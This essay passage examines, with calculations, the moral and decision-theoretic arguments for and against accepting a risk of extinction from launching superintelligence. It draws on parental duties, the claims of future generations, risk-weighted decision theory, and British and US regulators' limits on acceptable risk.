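Philosophers who write about special obligations, the duties people have to family and friends but not to strangers, often deny that loving someone just means giving their interests extra weight when adding up everyone's. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man has to check that morality permits him to favour her, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many". In 1997, Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing the other person's needs as special reasons to act. On this view, a parent who felt no particular responsibility for their child wouldn't fully value the relationship.

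These arguments explain why parents may favour their own children, but favouring a child isn't a reason to refuse a gamble that improves the child's prospects. Refusal makes more sense if a parent's responsibility is to protect the child rather than to give the child as many years of life as possible.

For example, a parent might think their main task is to get a child safely to adulthood. If the child has a 99% chance of growing up without a launch, a parent who considered nothing else would accept at most a 1% risk, however many centuries success would add. If the child had a disease with a 60% chance of killing them before adulthood, and a successful launch would cure it, the same parent would accept a risk of up to 60%. Parents reason similarly when they refuse a dangerous operation for a healthy child but agree to it for a very sick one.

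Giving the child's later life no value at all would be extreme. If those years count and are not discounted, reaching adulthood must have enormous value of its own to justify much caution. For a child with 70 years left, it would have to be worth 1,260 extra years of life to lower the break-even risk to 50%. At a 3% discount rate, a value of 34 discounted years would halve the child's break-even risk from 10% to 5%.

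A parent may also accept a risk personally and still think it wrong to impose it on a child. A healthy adult could volunteer for an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her and would otherwise give her 1,400 years of life. It doesn't follow that she may sign up her healthy six-year-old. If the operation will still be available in 12 years, she can let the child decide then. Adult strangers haven't agreed to a launch either, but they can argue about it and vote. Children's inability to choose for themselves is a good reason for delay, but it can't justify waiting until every child is old enough, because new children are always being born.

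The possibility of losing the whole family at once is harder to assess. If each member of a family of four faces a separate 10% risk of death, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them dies but only a one-in-10,000 chance that they all do. If they share a single 10% risk, there is a 10% chance that all four die, and otherwise they all survive. Someone who most wants the family to continue should much prefer the separate risks, while someone who most fears having to bury a child should prefer the shared one.

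### Refusing also leaves people to die

Bostrom's point that people are already dying applies to families too. A mother who opposes a launch may see her daughter grow up safely, but the daughter will still die of old age, and the mother may lose her own father next year.

One answer is that parents' duty not to endanger a child is stronger than their duty to save the child from ageing. Most parents would think it wrong to risk a child's life for a large inheritance, but they don't think they have wronged a child who dies at 85. This seems right for a healthy child, but it gives little guidance to a family with a dying member. A child with two years left to live has a break-even risk of 94% even at a 3% discount rate, and that child's parents have a duty to protect them too. The duty also can't rule out every risk, since parents accept small ones such as driving their children to visit their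 grandparents.

### What people pay for children's safety

Nobody has measured what risk of death parents would accept for a child in exchange for centuries of life. But researchers have studied how much people would pay for small reductions in a child's risk. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) reviewed seven studies that valued risks to children and adults by the same method.

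James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger ran one of these studies in 2007, asking a national sample of Americans about foodborne illness and car accidents. People said they would pay 1.8 times as much to reduce a child's risk of death as to reduce their own. The amounts rose nearly in proportion to the size of the reduction, which suggests that people understood the question.

The four surveys that Robinson and colleagues considered most useful gave ratios from 1.2 to 3.0. Two studies of actual purchases gave lower ratios, 1.0 for cars and 0.7 for bicycle helmets. The helmet study assumed that every helmet lasts four years. If children's helmets last two years and adults' last eight, its result reverses and children's safety is worth more than adults'. The published version of their review gives a range of 0.6 to 2.9, with most estimates above 1.5.

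A ratio of 1.8 could just reflect the number of years at stake. A parent with 40 years left who values every year equally should pay 1.75 times as much to protect a child who has 70. At a 3% discount rate, though, the difference in years would justify a ratio of only about 1.3. The estimates in *Willingness to pay for improving fatality risks and asthma symptoms* vary more with age. The value of preventing one death is highest for four-year-olds, at $14.1 million, and falls to $3.7 million at age 30. Remaining years alone can't explain this nearly fourfold difference.

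The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) briefly turned this research into policy. Its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) set the value of preventing one death at $13 million for adults and $26 million for children. The agency abandoned the higher value in February 2026. Its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) criticises the small number of surveys behind that value, some of which covered only parents in Milan or Orlando, and objects that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. The agency also had legal reasons and wanted to match other federal agencies, which use one value for all ages.

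Even if parents count a child's years double, the break-even risk changes little. For the parent with 40 years left and the child with 70, it falls from 96.1% to 95.7% without discounting, and from 19% to 16% at a 3% discount rate.

### Caution after a first child

People seem to become more cautious when they have children. *Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2015) used a German survey in which about 29,000 people aged 17 to 64 rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in up to seven years between 2004 and 2012. During that time, 1,243 of them had their first child. The study compared each person's answers over time and allowed for changes with age.

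In the year after the birth, women's ratings were 0.6 points lower than they would otherwise have been, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Men's fell by up to 0.42 points. The decline began about two years before the birth, so settling down may be part of the cause. A second child made no detectable difference.

The effect shrank as the first child grew up. When the child was 16 to 18, the effect was about 0.1 points for women and 0.2 for men, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits a duty to protect a dependent child better than it fits a concern for total years of life, since a teenager still has longer to live than their parents do.

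But the survey measures how people describe themselves, and their behavior may not change. A later version of the study, *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020), found the same change in attitudes but no change in how much risk people took in their working lives.

Parents may also protect themselves for their children's sake. According to *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions*, younger adults with children are willing to pay more to reduce their own health risks than those without, and the amount rises with each child. A parent who fears leaving a child without support has a good reason to avoid dangerous sports or a risky operation. But this fear, like Caplan's worry about the people he would leave behind, doesn't apply to a shared catastrophe.

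### Choosing for someone else

A parent deciding about a launch would also be deciding for their child. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Overall, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves, but they were more cautious for others in medical choices and bolder in choices about social life.

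*Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), a review by Polman and Wu, describes similar disagreement among studies. Some found that people take much more risk for others than for themselves, while some found no difference or the opposite. The average difference appears to be very small at most.

The possibility of loss may matter more. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a smaller review by Pavel Atanasov of 28 results from 18 studies. People were about a third of a standard deviation more cautious for others than for themselves when a choice could lead to a loss, but there was no clear difference when it could bring only gains.

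These results suggest that parents would be cautious about a launch, since it could kill their child. But in medical experiments, people choosing for someone else are more likely to refuse a treatment that might kill the patient and also more likely to accept one that prevents a deadly illness. So a parent's choice, too, may depend on whether they think of ageing as a disease.

People who choose cautiously for someone else are not always being kind. *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* (Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig, 2019) reports two experiments in which people learned the odds by sampling the possible results. Participants were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the risky option had the better average result, and the researchers traced this to people who had shown anti-social tendencies in a separate set of choices.

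Parents might refuse a launch because they fear blame, though they are unlikely to refuse out of spite. Batteux and colleagues mention evidence that doctors choose more cautiously for patients than for themselves because they worry about legal consequences. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* suggests that people prefer sure gains for others partly because others may blame them for a bad result. A parent who supported a launch might feel responsible if it killed their child, but few parents would blame themselves if their child eventually died of old age.

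## What do risks to future generations add?

Bostrom's averages include only people alive today, so they leave out all the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from living. People who think this makes the gamble worse have different reasons, which lead to very different break-even risks.

### Killing 99% or killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to believe the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the surviving 1% could have far more descendants than there are people alive today.

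If the population stayed at 10 billion for a billion years, people would live a total of 10¹⁹ years. Today's 8.2 billion people, with 40 years left each, have about one thirty-millionth of that total ahead of them. Someone who values every good year equally, whoever lives it, must therefore see the deaths of everyone now alive as a tiny part of what extinction would destroy.

The comparison depends on the population recovering after the first war. If family size depends mainly on custom, and not on how much land and wealth each person has, the population might stay 99% smaller than it would have been. The first war would then also prevent 99% of future lives, and the two wars would differ only by the last 1%.

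Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. They replaced his 99% with 80% to make recovery more believable. In the basic version, only about 23% of people saw the greater difference between the two catastrophes, as Parfit did. The share changed with the scenario:

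- about 44% when the victims were zebras
- about 47% when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them
- about 40% when the question spelled out the long-term consequences
- about 77% when survival would lead to a future better than today in every way.

So most people seem to judge a catastrophe by its immediate deaths, and they think more about the lost future when nobody dies or when someone points it out. The last result suggests that they also care how good that future would be. Their first answer to Parfit's question is therefore weak evidence that they don't care about future generations.

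### What is a century's delay worth?

If future lives count equally, reaching a good future quickly matters much less than reaching it at all, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, counting people who live as computer simulations. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years while our choices can delay technology by only years or decades. By his estimate, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

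The same reasoning applies to a billion-year future on Earth. If refusing a technology delays that future by 100 years and otherwise leaves it unchanged, refusal costs at most 100 years out of a billion. The break-even risk is therefore

100 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or one in ten million.

This assumes that the technology will be safe in a century. If it still carried a 5% risk then, the break-even risk today would be just over 5%. Someone who takes this view should wait for almost any reduction in risk, even though hardly anyone alive today would live to benefit.

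But the break-even risk rises sharply if refusal could mean missing the good future altogether. For the table, we can assume that the technology would make each year of humanity's future ten times as good:

| What refusing leads to | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| The same future, 100 years later | About 1 in 10 million |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the delay becomes permanent | 0.9% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that another danger, which the technology would have removed, kills everyone first | 10% |
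| The technology never arrives | 90% |

The impersonal view doesn't always favour refusal. A person who counts all future lives has even more reason than Bostrom's heart patient to worry about a permanent ban, because it would deny every later generation the technology's benefits.

The one-in-ten-million figure also depends on humanity having a very long future. If some unavoidable danger had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average and could lose almost 10% of its expected future by delaying a century. Discounting later generations' welfare by 0.1% a year has the same effect. At a 3% discount rate, the loss could be 95%, so counting future people makes little difference if we discount their lives heavily.

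### Why a lower discount rate can favour risk

Jones examined what happens in his second model, where society either adopts AI permanently or never does, if later generations count for more. He subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate, because later years have more people in them, and then lowers the result from 1% to −0.45%. The break-even risks for unlimited consumption change as follows:

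| Curvature over consumption | Deaths unchanged: 1% | Deaths unchanged: −0.45% | Deaths halved: 1% | Deaths halved: −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

With γ = 2, giving the future more weight more than halves the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but triples it if AI also halves the death rate. To see why, we can add the death rate to −0.45%. This gives 0.55% a year at today's death rate of 1%, and 0.05% if the death rate falls to 0.5%. On the scale where the best life that money can buy is worth 7 a year:

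- never adopting AI is worth 7/0.0055 − 1/(0.0055 + 0.02), or about 1,234
- unlimited consumption alone is worth 7/0.0055, or about 1,273
- unlimited consumption with half as many deaths is worth 7/0.0005, or 14,000.

Wealth adds only about 39 to the value of refusing. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling, and the period before that is a small part of a long future. Extinction would destroy all of that future, so the break-even risk is 3.1%. This break-even risk falls to zero as the combined rate approaches zero.

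The much larger gain from fewer deaths comes mainly from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, it would be almost 150 times as large as it would otherwise be. The benefit of longer lives accumulates over generations, and with a low discount rate, the benefits to later generations still add significantly to the total.

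Jones argues that this assumption about births isn't essential. In another example, the same number of people are born every year and live for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk. That is still very high but well below 91%, so much of the original result comes from endless population growth.

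Even the 50% figure depends on the world having room for more people. If the world can support only a fixed number at a time, people who live twice as long must have half as many children. The total number of years lived doesn't change, and the break-even risk for γ = 2 falls back to 3.1%. A planner could avoid this only by valuing one life of 200 years more than two lives of 100, and adding up years gives no reason to do that.

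### Can we owe anything to people who may never exist?

Some people object to risking extinction because they think we have duties to future generations, not because they think a larger total is better. Parfit found a difficulty with such duties, called the non-identity problem. Large decisions change when people have children and with whom, and a child conceived at a different time is a different person. A few generations after superintelligence arrived, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it.

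Suppose a launch leaves people in 200 years with lives that are worth living, but much worse than the lives a different population would have had if we had waited. The people who exist can't complain that we made them worse off, since they would not have existed if we had waited. The better-off population can't complain either, because it never exists. Mogensen concludes that our reasons for making the better choice in such cases must be impersonal, since we don't seem to owe that choice to anyone.

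The problem is even harder for extinction, because no later generation would exist to be wronged. Duties to particular future people therefore add little to the case against a technology that would kill everyone. They are a better reason to avoid a future in which people survive in misery, because someone whose life is not worth living can reasonably complain that we risked creating that life.

Such duties also matter for children who will be alive when a delayed launch happens. About 130 million babies are born each year, so launching in ten years would endanger more than a billion children whom Bostrom's formula for the best delay leaves out. Once those children exist, their claims will be as strong as anyone's, and with discounting the young should accept the least risk. A planner who knows they will exist has good reason to aim for a safer launch than the formula recommends.

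### What living people would lose

People can have reasons to care about humanity's future that don't depend on the interests of future people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagined learning that you would live a full life but that the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after your death. He also considered the scenario in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have any more children. No one dies early in that scenario, yet he thought people would find it deeply depressing. They might see little point in cancer research or in improving institutions, and even music and food might give them less pleasure.

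Scheffler concluded that, in some respects, the existence of strangers who will live after us matters more to us than our own survival. If he is right, the person-affecting view should count this concern, because people who are already alive have it.

A person could include it in Bostrom's calculation by deciding how many years of their own life humanity's continuation is worth. If the answer is k years, the launch risks 40 + k years for a chance of 1,400 + k, and

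break-even risk = 1 − (40 + k)/(1,400 + k).

If a person values humanity's continuation as much as 100 years of their own life, the break-even risk is still 91%. It falls to 57% with 1,000 years and 12% with 10,000. At a 3% discount rate, less concern for humanity's continuation is enough to lower the break-even risk noticeably. It falls from 44% to 27% if the person values humanity's continuation as much as 20 discounted years of their own life, slightly more than they have left.

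We may not be able to use Scheffler's cases in this way. The people in them live with the knowledge of what is coming, while a sudden catastrophe would leave nobody to feel despair. In that case, the loss counts only if a person's life can go worse because something they cared about failed, even if they never find out. That seems plausible for at least some people, such as a cancer researcher who wants patients to recover and not just to believe that they will.

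### The argument over leaving future people out

Bostrom acknowledges that existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal view. He postponed the impersonal analysis, and in a preface to the forum version of the 2026 paper he says it "might never get done".

Bostrom had already argued in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians who count only existing people should put more emphasis on speed, so the 2026 paper may not reflect a change of mind. But it surprised readers who knew him mainly for his warnings about extinction.

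Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, complains that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern for future generations, because its discussion of caring about others covers only people alive today. He also doubts that the model reflects what most people want. He thinks that if people were asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would dismiss the question sooner than name even 1%.

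Haggstrom defends informed consent as a remedy in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Requiring majority consent would protect living people who don't want to gamble, but future generations can't vote, so a majority of living people could agree to risk everything that comes after them to lengthen their own lives.

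Haggstrom objects that Bostrom should have kept to the impersonal view, but he also fears that politicians will take the life-expectancy argument literally. He had the same fear about Bostrom's 2013 calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Haggstrom wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that calculation literally, and his fear is more urgent now.

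On the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, one critic argued that his choice of moral framework had already settled the answer. People can care about extinction without caring equally about present and future generations. The critic thought almost any politician would call it a disaster if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. Governments also plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead.

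Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts for future ones to pay. The person-affecting view is therefore closer to how governments decide than the impersonal view, which counts all possible people equally. He asked whether his earlier papers, which took the impersonal view, deserved the same criticism.

Others defended the person-affecting view itself. One objected that if 10²³ possible future people count fully, the billions now alive count for almost nothing by comparison. Another denied that the view is selfish, since people can devote their lives to others and still doubt that creating happy people helps anyone. This defender added that a better version would count living people's wish for humanity to survive, much as Scheffler's argument suggests.

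These replies reasonably answer the charge that the view is immoral, but they don't make it a safe basis for policy. Suppose that launching now would give today's population 1,400 years each, while waiting a century would bring the same long future safely, but after they had died. If each year of later people's lives counts for a millionth as much as a year of a present person's, the break-even risk is about 52%. It falls to 10% with a weight of one in 100,000, and to about 1% with one in 10,000. These figures assume a billion-year future with 10 billion people, and a shorter future would matter less. Even so, someone could care very little about each person in the distant future and still reject most of the risks that would be worth taking on the person-affecting average.

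### When caution favours extinction

So far, extinction has been the worst outcome in the comparison. Pettigrew points out that humanity might instead survive for a very long time in misery, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small ruling group. This possibility makes survival a gamble too, and someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight might prefer extinction to taking it.

His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extremely high level of happiness:

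| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A middling future | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion.

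Someone who goes by the average should support the Happy Future Fund. The happy future contributes 10¹⁴ to the average and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹², so the donation is worth about a billion very happy years of life. But if the donor uses Buchak's formula with a risk function of p^1.5, as the moderately cautious birdwatcher did, the contributions change:

- happy future: 10¹⁹ × (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 × 10¹¹
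- miserable future: −10¹⁹ × [1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5], or about −1.5 × 10¹².

The happy future is still 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but it now gets only about a fifth as much weight. The middling future adds too little to make up the difference. Survival as a whole therefore scores below extinction, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation. With these numbers, the recommendation changes at an exponent of about 1.4.

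Pettigrew then argues that even donors who are not cautious should do the same. He thinks more risk-averse people deserve extra weight, as they did among the roped climbers, and future populations will probably include many of them.

He considers several ways to avoid this result. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.5, the happy future's value would have to rise about 2.5-fold to change the result, and with 1.6 about eightfold. Counting animals or conscious machines may not help, because they could suffer in the miserable future too. He also doesn't think it is enough that people want humanity to continue, or that earlier generations made sacrifices for its future, because they want, or wanted, it to continue in a good way.

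The conclusion depends on the chances of the long futures, but not on the probability of extinction. If the happy future has a probability of one in 1,000 and the miserable one a probability of one in 100,000, the happy future is still 100 times as likely. But the same donor would now support the Happy Future Fund, because a risk function of p^1.5 reduces the weight of a one-in-1,000 chance much less than that of a much smaller chance. If the probabilities are 10% and 0.1%, the exponent has to be about 3 before the donor favours extinction. The argument therefore depends on both risk aversion and the best future being extremely unlikely.

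Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving money to end humanity. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and he hopes the argument will make people think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral choices.

### Whose caution counts?

Mogensen is replying to the claim that even donors who tolerate risk should defer to other people's risk aversion. His principle of starting with each person's prospects is hard to apply when the gamble determines who exists. Someone who may never be born has no welfare level in the outcomes where they don't exist, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for them. We could set their welfare in those outcomes at zero, but Mogensen finds this no more credible than assigning a temperature to logic.

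Another option is to judge each person's prospects on the assumption that their population exists, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen shows that this fails too, using an example with three equally likely states and a risk function of p²:

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
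| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Doesn't exist |

Each state has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10, so the gamble scores 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or 6.67. Now suppose that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a welfare of 1. States 2 and 3 then have the same population, so the method treats them as one uncertain prospect. Afryea and Beom-seok each face an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba faces an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. Their total of 5.25 replaces the 10 in each of those states. Adding Csaba, whose life is worth living, therefore lowers the gamble's score to 4.56, even though nobody is worse off.

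We could also count only people who are certain to exist, but then respecting people's attitudes to risk would give us almost no guidance about the distant future. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone should adopt future people's caution, but it doesn't apply to a donor who is cautious on their own account and wants to avoid the worst total outcome.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, find a further problem with deferring to the risk attitudes of people who don't exist yet. They imagine someone who can have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their settled thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, deferring to that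 child's attitude to risk implies that the choice was wrong, since a cautious person would have waited and a risk-lover would not have.

They also doubt that the climbers' case supports giving cautious people extra weight. The leader may have to turn back just because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. Under this explanation, a doctor could also perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

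Their most practical objection applies to cautious donors as well. Someone who fears a miserable future can work against permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a good or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to end humanity could even increase the danger, because billions of people won't voluntarily stop having children, and violent attempts might leave survivors in a ruined or oppressive world.

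Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a strange consequence of risk-weighting. Suppose that civilizations on two planets share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100 for each planet, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100. With a risk function of p², letting one planet take this gamble scores −2, so extinction, worth 0, is slightly better. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet still takes the gamble and the total is −2. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has an even chance of being able to prevent the other civilization too. Yet waiting scores −15.5, even though it might let humanity stop a gamble that scores worse than extinction. Risk-weighting can therefore count against gaining a useful option, as it did for the woman who refused a safety test.

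### Caution can point either way

A person who gives bad outcomes extra weight needs to know which outcome is worst and which choice makes it more likely. Suppose a happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100. Without some new technology, there is an 80% chance of a happy future and a 20% chance of a miserable one. With it, there is a 58% chance of a happy future and a 42% chance of extinction.

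The expected value is 60 without the technology and 58 with it, so someone who maximizes expected value should refuse it. For a more cautious person with a risk function of p², refusing scores 28 and accepting scores about 34, so they should accept the technology despite its 42% chance of causing extinction. If failure led to misery instead of extinction, accepting would score about −33, and the same person should refuse.

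## What risks do governments, companies and the public accept in practice?

Regulators of dangerous industries decide what risk of death a technology may impose on people who never agreed to it. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees risks at work and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees those at nuclear sites. Both treat some risks as unacceptable almost regardless of the benefits, and others as so small that inspectors rarely ask for further precautions. Most risks fall in between, and people tolerate them for the sake of jobs, electricity and other benefits.

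The table combines figures from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) and ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

| Risk in Britain | Unacceptable above (per year) | Regulators rarely press below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accident that kills 50 or more at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | – |
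| Radiation accident that kills 100 or more at a nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Most of these numbers are guidelines, and few industries come near the limits on individual risk. In 1999–2000, about one British construction worker in 21,000 died at work. Public concern can lead to stricter rules than the numbers would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license adventure centres, though such deaths had been rare.

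The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its safety goals for nuclear power relative to other dangers. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people nearby already face. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the added risk should be at most one in two million a year. A similar 0.1% goal applies to deaths from cancer. The commission has insisted that these are goals, not limits.

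Designers usually check their reactors against two simpler targets. In What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, these are a yearly chance below one in 10,000 of damage to the reactor core and below one in 100,000 of a large early release of radiation. If 100 reactors each had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, they would average one such accident a century.

### Putting a price on safety

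British law requires companies to keep reducing a risk, even after they have met the limit on it, until the money, time or trouble that further measures would take is grossly out of proportion to the safety they would bring.

This test needs a value for preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001. Suppose a nuclear site could install a system that cuts the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 people from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Over 40 years, it would prevent

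100 × 0.000009 × 40 = 0.036 deaths on average,

which is worth £36,000. ONR has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10. On that basis, the site should install the system if it costs up to £360,000.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. At that value, a person should want about $1,420 a year to accept a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000. The same calculation gives $710,000 for a single 5% risk. That figure is much less reliable because economists infer the value from small risks, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million.

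Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, since a large enough benefit can justify any danger. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives this as a reason not to rely on the method alone. HSE believes that society rejects some risks because harm is too likely, and others because the consequences would be too extreme, however improbable.

### How do these limits compare with break-even risks?

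A person exposed for 40 years to a hazard at the British limit, a one in 10,000 risk of death a year, has about a 0.4% chance of dying from it. Bostrom's break-even risk for launching superintelligence is 97% without discounting and 44% at a 3% discount rate. The lowest figures from Jones's published model, about 2% for an AI that only makes people richer, are still five times the 40-year total that a British regulator would allow.

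The benefits explain much of the difference. A power station offers its neighbours electricity and perhaps jobs, rather than 1,400 years of life. HSE accepts that dangerous things can save lives overall. It points out that electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. However, the yearly risk from electricity is about one in a million, so this doesn't show that HSE would accept a large risk for a large enough gain in life expectancy.

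Regulators also express their limits per year, while a launch is a single event. Anyone could make a dangerous gamble look safe by promising a long enough life afterwards and averaging the risk over it. For example, a 10% risk of death spread over 1,400 years comes to one in 14,000 a year, which would satisfy the British limit for the public. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, published for consultation in 2026, says that a site shouldn't justify a period of high risk solely by averaging it over a longer time.

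The limits for large accidents are even harder to apply to extinction. One common way to extend them is to require that an accident with ten times as many deaths be ten times less likely. Starting from HSE's limit for 50 deaths, this would limit the chance of killing 8.2 billion people to about one in 820 billion a year, while the limit on individual risk would allow one in 10,000. HSE designed its rule for large accidents around major industrial sites, and warns that it may not suit even burst dams or crowded stadiums.

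### When nobody knows the odds

Engineers can use records of thousands of earlier cases to estimate the chance that a pump or valve will fail. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, and people may dislike a gamble more when they don't know its odds.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people prefer the first urn when betting on red, and also when betting on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, because each colour would have to make up less than half of the balls. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. It differs from the caution in Buchak's theory, which applies even when people know the probabilities.

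Howard Raiffa replied that people could flip a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which would make their chance of winning from the second urn exactly one half, whatever it contained. This is a good reason not to fear the second urn, but nobody can remove the unknown risk of a technology by flipping a coin.

People who dislike ambiguity can judge each option by its least favourable odds, as in the first section. Suppose the risk of a launch could be anything from 5% to 50%. At a 3% discount rate, launching at a 50% risk is worth 16.3 years and refusing is worth 18.2, so an ambiguity-averse person refuses. Someone who used the middle of the range would launch.

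But the future without a launch is also uncertain. If war or an engineered pandemic could plausibly cut average remaining life from 40 years to 20, refusing to launch is worth only 12.5 discounted years in the worst case, and the same cautious person should launch. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours refusing only if the odds are better known without a launch than with one.

A more extreme rule, *maximin*, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Harsanyi objected to it with the case of a New Yorker who can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for a much better one. Under maximin, the New Yorker should keep the dull job however safe the flight is, because the plane might crash. The rule also provides no clear guidance on superintelligence, because everyone might die with or without it.

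### The precautionary principle

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a mild version of the precautionary principle, because it rules out only one reason for delay. Stronger versions require people who want to use a technology to show first that it is safe.

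The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that delays a new drug may protect patients from side effects but leave others to die of the disease. He thought people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly warns that banning one solvent may lead companies to use a more hazardous one.

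Bostrom's argument closely matches this objection. The deaths that occur while the world waits are certain, but a rule against new dangers can easily leave them out because they are familiar.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 with a narrower principle. He would use maximin only against realistic threats, and only if three conditions hold:

- people have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about what they could gain above the outcome that caution guarantees
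- the outcomes they are trying to avoid are unacceptable.

The first condition plausibly holds for superintelligence. The second depends on how people value longer lives. Under one of the utility curves with a ceiling, a person gets 86% of all possible value from their next 40 years and has little more to gain, whereas someone who values the thousandth year as much as the first has almost everything to gain. Caution also has to guarantee an acceptable outcome, which it may do for a healthy 20-year-old but not for a patient with months to live. So the narrower principle avoids Sunstein's objection, but people who disagree about the gamble will also disagree about whether the principle applies.

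HSE uses a less drastic form of precaution. It requires stricter controls the more uncertain a danger is and the more it threatens irreversible harm or harm to future generations. It also tells assessors not to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, though a long and thorough search that finds no danger is some evidence of safety.

### Current estimates of the danger from AI

In a survey published in 2024, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones notes that the mean estimates were above 10%, so a minority must have given much higher answers.

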